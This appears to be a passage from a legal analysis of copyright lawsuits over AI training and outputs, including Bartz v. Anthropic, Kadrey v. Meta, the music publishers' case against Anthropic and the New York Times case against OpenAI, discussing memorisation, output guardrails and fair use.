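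Alsup's treatment of the scanned books suggests how he might have approached this question. He left their further distribution open to a separate claim, and publishing a model that contains a book looks like that kind of further use. Cooper and colleagues make a similar distinction. They see a strong argument for fair use if a model memorizes text but produces only non-infringing outputs, because the copy inside it is a step towards something else. When a company sells or releases the model, the model is the product, and the precedents on internal copying fit less well.

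*Kadrey* is the closest American decision, since Meta releases Llama under a free licence. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc* notes that Chhabria still found the training "highly transformative". He had earlier dismissed a claim that the Llama models were themselves infringing derivative works, calling it nonsensical, according to Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v Meta*. He reasoned that nobody could understand the models as a recasting or adaptation of the plaintiffs' books. That reasoning is persuasive for *Sandman Slim* but much harder to maintain for *Harry Potter*, which about 100 lines of ordinary code can extract almost intact from Llama 3.1 70B.

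Cooper and colleagues conservatively estimate that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times. A court that considered the model an infringing copy could treat each download as an unlawful distribution, award statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work, and order the model destroyed. The harm to authors is probably much smaller than these penalties, because anyone who wants a free *Harry Potter* can find a pirated copy far more easily. The researchers see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones, but they suggest that lawmakers may be less inclined to shield a company that made training choices known to increase memorization, such as deliberately duplicating particular books.

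## Output filters and the claims left open for later cases

Lawyers who wrote about the order in 2025 largely agreed that it left questions about outputs undecided. Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* called the order a win for AI companies on training, but noted that Alsup did not address whether the outputs of products like Claude infringe or could themselves be fair use. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that has since taken OpenAI's side in a similar case, called outputs "very much a live issue" in its *Bartz v. Anthropic*. It expected AI to produce many works that closely resemble existing ones, whether or not users intend this.

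Skadden expected evidence of infringing outputs to be critical in later cases. Its lawyers wrote that Alsup and Chhabria both repeatedly indicated that they would probably have ruled differently with such evidence. That slightly overstates Alsup's position, because he referred to "a different case" without saying who would have won it.

The law professor Pamela Samuelson, in Wolters Kluwer's *Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe?*, called the two rulings "mixed bags" and said *Bartz* gave AI companies the "greener light". She noted that Chhabria also relied on filters, crediting Meta's evidence that they kept Llama from repeating more than small pieces of a book. Neither judge had to decide how the law applies when filters fail.

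### Two separate claims about outputs

Edward Lee's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2025) came closest to saying what would happen if a model's outputs did infringe. Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 July 2025 that he agreed with the results in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. But he said that if a model "routinely produces outputs that are infringing", there might not be fair use "even in the training", because the model's guardrails were insufficient and the company would have used more of the works than it reasonably needed to develop a model. He added that outputs are separate uses, which can infringe on their own.

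So infringing outputs could support two different claims, and a copyright owner might win one and lose the other.

| | An output infringes | Training was unfair because outputs infringe |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner must show | One output that copies protected expression from the owner's work | Enough infringing outputs to change the weighing of the four factors |
| Role of guardrails | They prevent copies but do not excuse one that gets through | They are evidence that the company trained the model for a different purpose |
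| What the company risks | Damages for that work, and perhaps an order to block it | Liability for having trained on the work at all |

Lee did not say how often "routinely" is, and no American court has set a number. It is also unclear whose books count. If a model often reproduces *Harry Potter*, J. K. Rowling has a good argument that training on her book harmed its market. An author whose novel the model never reproduces has a much weaker one, because the fourth fair use factor concerns the market for that author's own work.

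Lee returned to the subject in April 2026 with Rebecca Tushnet, another copyright professor, in *Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors*, which supported Anthropic against a group of music publishers. They argued that if Anthropic had "implemented reasonable guardrails", the outputs that users later generate are separate uses and should not count against training. They relied on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, the Supreme Court's 2023 decision about a portrait of Prince that Warhol had based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph. The Court considered only the foundation's licensing of the portrait to a magazine in 2016, not Warhol's creation of it in 1984. Lee and Tushnet compared training to making the portrait and an output to licensing it.

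The analogy protects training better than outputs, since the Court ruled against the foundation on the purpose of the licence. The professors also separated training from outputs only on the condition that there were reasonable guardrails. This condition fits Lee's warning to the Senate, but it means a judge ruling on training could not ignore outputs entirely. Someone would first have to show that the guardrails were reasonable, which nobody had to do in *Bartz*.

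### What the settlement left open

The *Bartz* settlement preserved one of these claims and mostly ended the other. Judge Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave it final approval on 20 July 2026, in her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*. It covers 482,460 works and pays about $3,000 for each, before costs and fees. Some class members objected that the settlement might give up their rights over AI outputs. She overruled their objections because it does not, quoting Alsup's explanation from October 2025 that class members "do not give up claims about past AI outputs".

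Class members did give up their claims over past inputs, meaning the pirating and copying of their books at every stage before output. An author in the class can therefore still sue if Claude gave someone an infringing copy of her book, but she can no longer argue that Anthropic's past training on it was not fair use because Claude reproduces it. The release does not cover anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025, so she could make that argument about a model trained on her book since then. Copyright owners who opted out, covering 1,802 works, kept all their claims, as did anyone whose book was not on the list.

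The settlement paid for past copying but did not give Anthropic permission to reproduce the books for users. An author who sues over Claude's outputs needs evidence that Claude reproduced her book.

### What can come out and what does

Such evidence now exists for a few books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly all of two in-copyright books from a deployed Claude model in 2025. They tried eleven in-copyright books in total, however, and most of their experiments on these yielded a tenth of the text or less.

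This does not contradict Alsup's ruling, because the authors had conceded the point. But at least for those two books, Anthropic's safeguards did not always work.

In its dispute with *The New York Times* and other news publishers, OpenAI offered evidence from an expert who searched a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction, or about one per 833,000 conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). PayAuthors paraphrases OpenAI as saying that the publishers' own experts found "similarly tiny rates", but it gives no figure for them, and the full brief is under seal.

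Ahmed and colleagues tested whether someone who tries to extract a book can do so, while OpenAI's expert measured how often copied text came out when people used ChatGPT for their own purposes. A service might be able to produce a whole novel and still almost never do so, because few people ask for one or because its safeguards stop most who do.

Recovering a work's text from a model bears on whether the model holds a copy, while lost sales depend on how often readers get the text and how much of it they get. A claim over a single infringing output depends on neither frequency nor amount, because one infringing copy is enough.

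OpenAI's rate is also of limited use for judging its guardrails, because the denominator includes every kind of conversation. Most people who use ChatGPT are asking for help with an email or some code, and those conversations reveal little about what happens when someone asks for a newspaper article. The share of such requests that produced copied text would be a better measure of the guardrails, while the rate across all conversations is a better measure of total harm. At OpenAI's rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 120 verbatim copies daily. Sampling error is a smaller problem. If OpenAI's expert picked the conversations at random, sampling error alone would put the true rate between about one in 560,000 and one in 1.3 million.

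In July 2026 the news publishers also asked for sanctions against OpenAI over the underlying records, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They accused the company of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search outputs for their content. If the accusations are true, the 24 instances deserve less weight.

The law professor Matthew Sag thinks actual use should decide the question. In his brief in the OpenAI case, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he argued that transformativeness "is measured by outputs under realistic conditions". He formally supports neither party, though he argues that OpenAI's training was highly transformative.

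His test is sensible for market harm, which depends on what ordinary users receive, but it is less convincing as a complete answer. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit considered what determined searchers could collect, and was reassured that it was no more than 16% of a book, in scattered fragments. In their two best cases, Ahmed and colleagues recovered far more than that from Claude, and in order.

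### The music publishers' case against Anthropic

*Concord v. Anthropic* is the main test of what Alsup left open, because it involves the same company and AI system but includes the claim the *Bartz* plaintiffs did not make. The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics. The case is before Judge Eumi Lee of the court where Alsup served.

Lyrics pose a harder problem for Anthropic than books do, because a single guardrail failure may let Claude reproduce an entire song in one answer. Popular lyrics are also more likely to be memorized because they appear on many websites.

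In January 2025, Judge Lee approved an agreement between Anthropic and the publishers on guardrails. Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing the publishers' lyrics and to apply them to new models, and the publishers could report failures for Anthropic to investigate. The agreement did not settle whether earlier outputs had infringed. In October 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the publishers' claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by its users.

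The publishers then asked Judge Lee to rule without a trial that Anthropic infringed the lyrics to 499 songs. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), they say in their March 2026 motion that Anthropic copied all 499 to train Claude, and that Claude responded to requests with the lyrics, distorted versions of them, and AI-written substitutes. They argue that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* differ because the plaintiffs in those cases showed no infringing output.

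Anthropic answered in April with a motion of its own, described in PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Anthropic argued that training on the lyrics was fair use, as in *Bartz*, and that if an output infringes, the direct infringer is the person who prompted Claude. It also said that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the outputs they complained about.

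This argument became more important when the publishers dropped their claims over infringement by users, the night before Anthropic filed. Lee and Tushnet cite *Cox v. Sony*, a Supreme Court decision from earlier in 2026, to support the point that Anthropic is not liable for its users' infringement once those claims are gone. The decision may also explain why the publishers dropped them. The publishers now have to show that Anthropic itself made the copies.

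American courts require "volition" for direct copyright infringement, meaning conduct by the defendant that causes the copying. A shop that lets customers use a photocopier is not usually treated as making the copies itself. The publishers replied in August that Anthropic's guardrails prove it controls what Claude writes and therefore acts with volition, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

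Guardrails had helped Anthropic in *Bartz*, and the publishers now want to use them as evidence of its responsibility. That seems unfair to a company that was trying to prevent infringement. Many photocopiers are built not to copy banknotes, but that does not make a copy shop responsible for whatever else its customers copy. The publishers' better argument is that the lyrics come from Anthropic's model, since a Claude user may type only a song's title, while a photocopier customer brings the original.

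Anthropic's point about the publishers' agents is strongest on frequency, because outputs that a plaintiff's own investigators requested are poor evidence of what ordinary users receive. The publishers can also hardly claim that they lost sales through those requests. But the outputs still show what Claude would have given anyone else who asked the same thing.

The two sides also disagree about when Anthropic added copyright guardrails. The publishers say it did so only after they sued, while Anthropic says it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them. The timing matters because a better filter today does not undo a copy that Claude delivered in 2023. If both sides have credible evidence, a judge cannot resolve this factual dispute without a trial.

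On fair use, Anthropic said that it had no particular need for these lyrics, which it collected along with other text from the web. The publishers replied that it therefore had no justification for copying them. They also say that Anthropic wanted Claude to answer requests for lyrics, which would give the copying much the same purpose as a lyrics website. Alsup's reasoning gives Anthropic an answer to the first argument, because he did not ask whether training needed any particular book. That reasoning would not help Anthropic much if the publishers proved that it wanted Claude to recite songs.

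The publishers also argue that AI-written songs are flooding streaming services and diluting the market. Anthropic quoted Universal's March 2026 statement to investors that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue".

Judge Lee heard a full day of arguments on 21 October 2026 but did not rule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). She appeared open to the view that training was fair use, and said that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She also wondered how to "slice and dice" the case. At a second hearing at the end of the month, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An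 Answer'*.

Her concern about categories is understandable, because each kind of output calls for a different analysis. A complete lyric is a copy, and the main dispute is over who made it. A mash-up may not take enough protected expression to infringe, and if it does, it may have a separate fair use defence. A new lyric in the style of a well-known songwriter may copy nothing protected, so it hurts Anthropic only if Judge Lee accepts Chhabria's theory of market dilution. Because Alsup rejected that theory, *Bartz* helps Anthropic most with new lyrics and least with complete lyrics.

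There appears to be no ruling yet on the 499 songs. In a separate lawsuit, a federal judge in California dismissed claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over more than 20,000 songs in early November, but the publishers may amend their complaint (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

### The news publishers' case against OpenAI

The other large test is in New York, where *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Judge Sidney Stein now has that case and a dozen similar ones, including one by the Authors Guild (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The news publishers alone assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Both sides asked for summary judgment in September 2026, and on 6 November Stein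 accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. He does not appear to have ruled yet.

Judge Stein's decision will be the first in the Second Circuit on whether training these models is fair use, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims, as Sag points out in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* (2026). Stein will have to consider how much text reaches the public because he is bound by the Google Books decision, which did not bind Alsup. Unlike Alsup, he has a disputed record on that point.

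The news publishers' motion covers only training, but OpenAI used its count of 24 verbatim outputs to oppose it. So both sides are already arguing over whether infringing outputs can make training unfair, regardless of what happens to claims over individual articles.

In a September 2026 filing, the US government urged Stein to separate internal training from public outputs. It argued that courts should not treat training as infringement unless some distinct use substitutes for protected expression, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. If Stein agrees, evidence that ChatGPT recites articles would support claims over those outputs but do little to show that training infringes. If he follows Edward Lee's suggestion to the Senate, he will have to decide whether one in 833,000 is "routine". On that figure alone, it seems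 unlikely to be.

Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, thinks OpenAI's training is probably fair but ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers probably is not. OpenAI also insists that web browsing is separate from training. This copying does not depend on memorization, since the text comes from a live page rather than the model's weights. Even a model that had memorized nothing could therefore need a filter to keep it from reproducing someone else's article.
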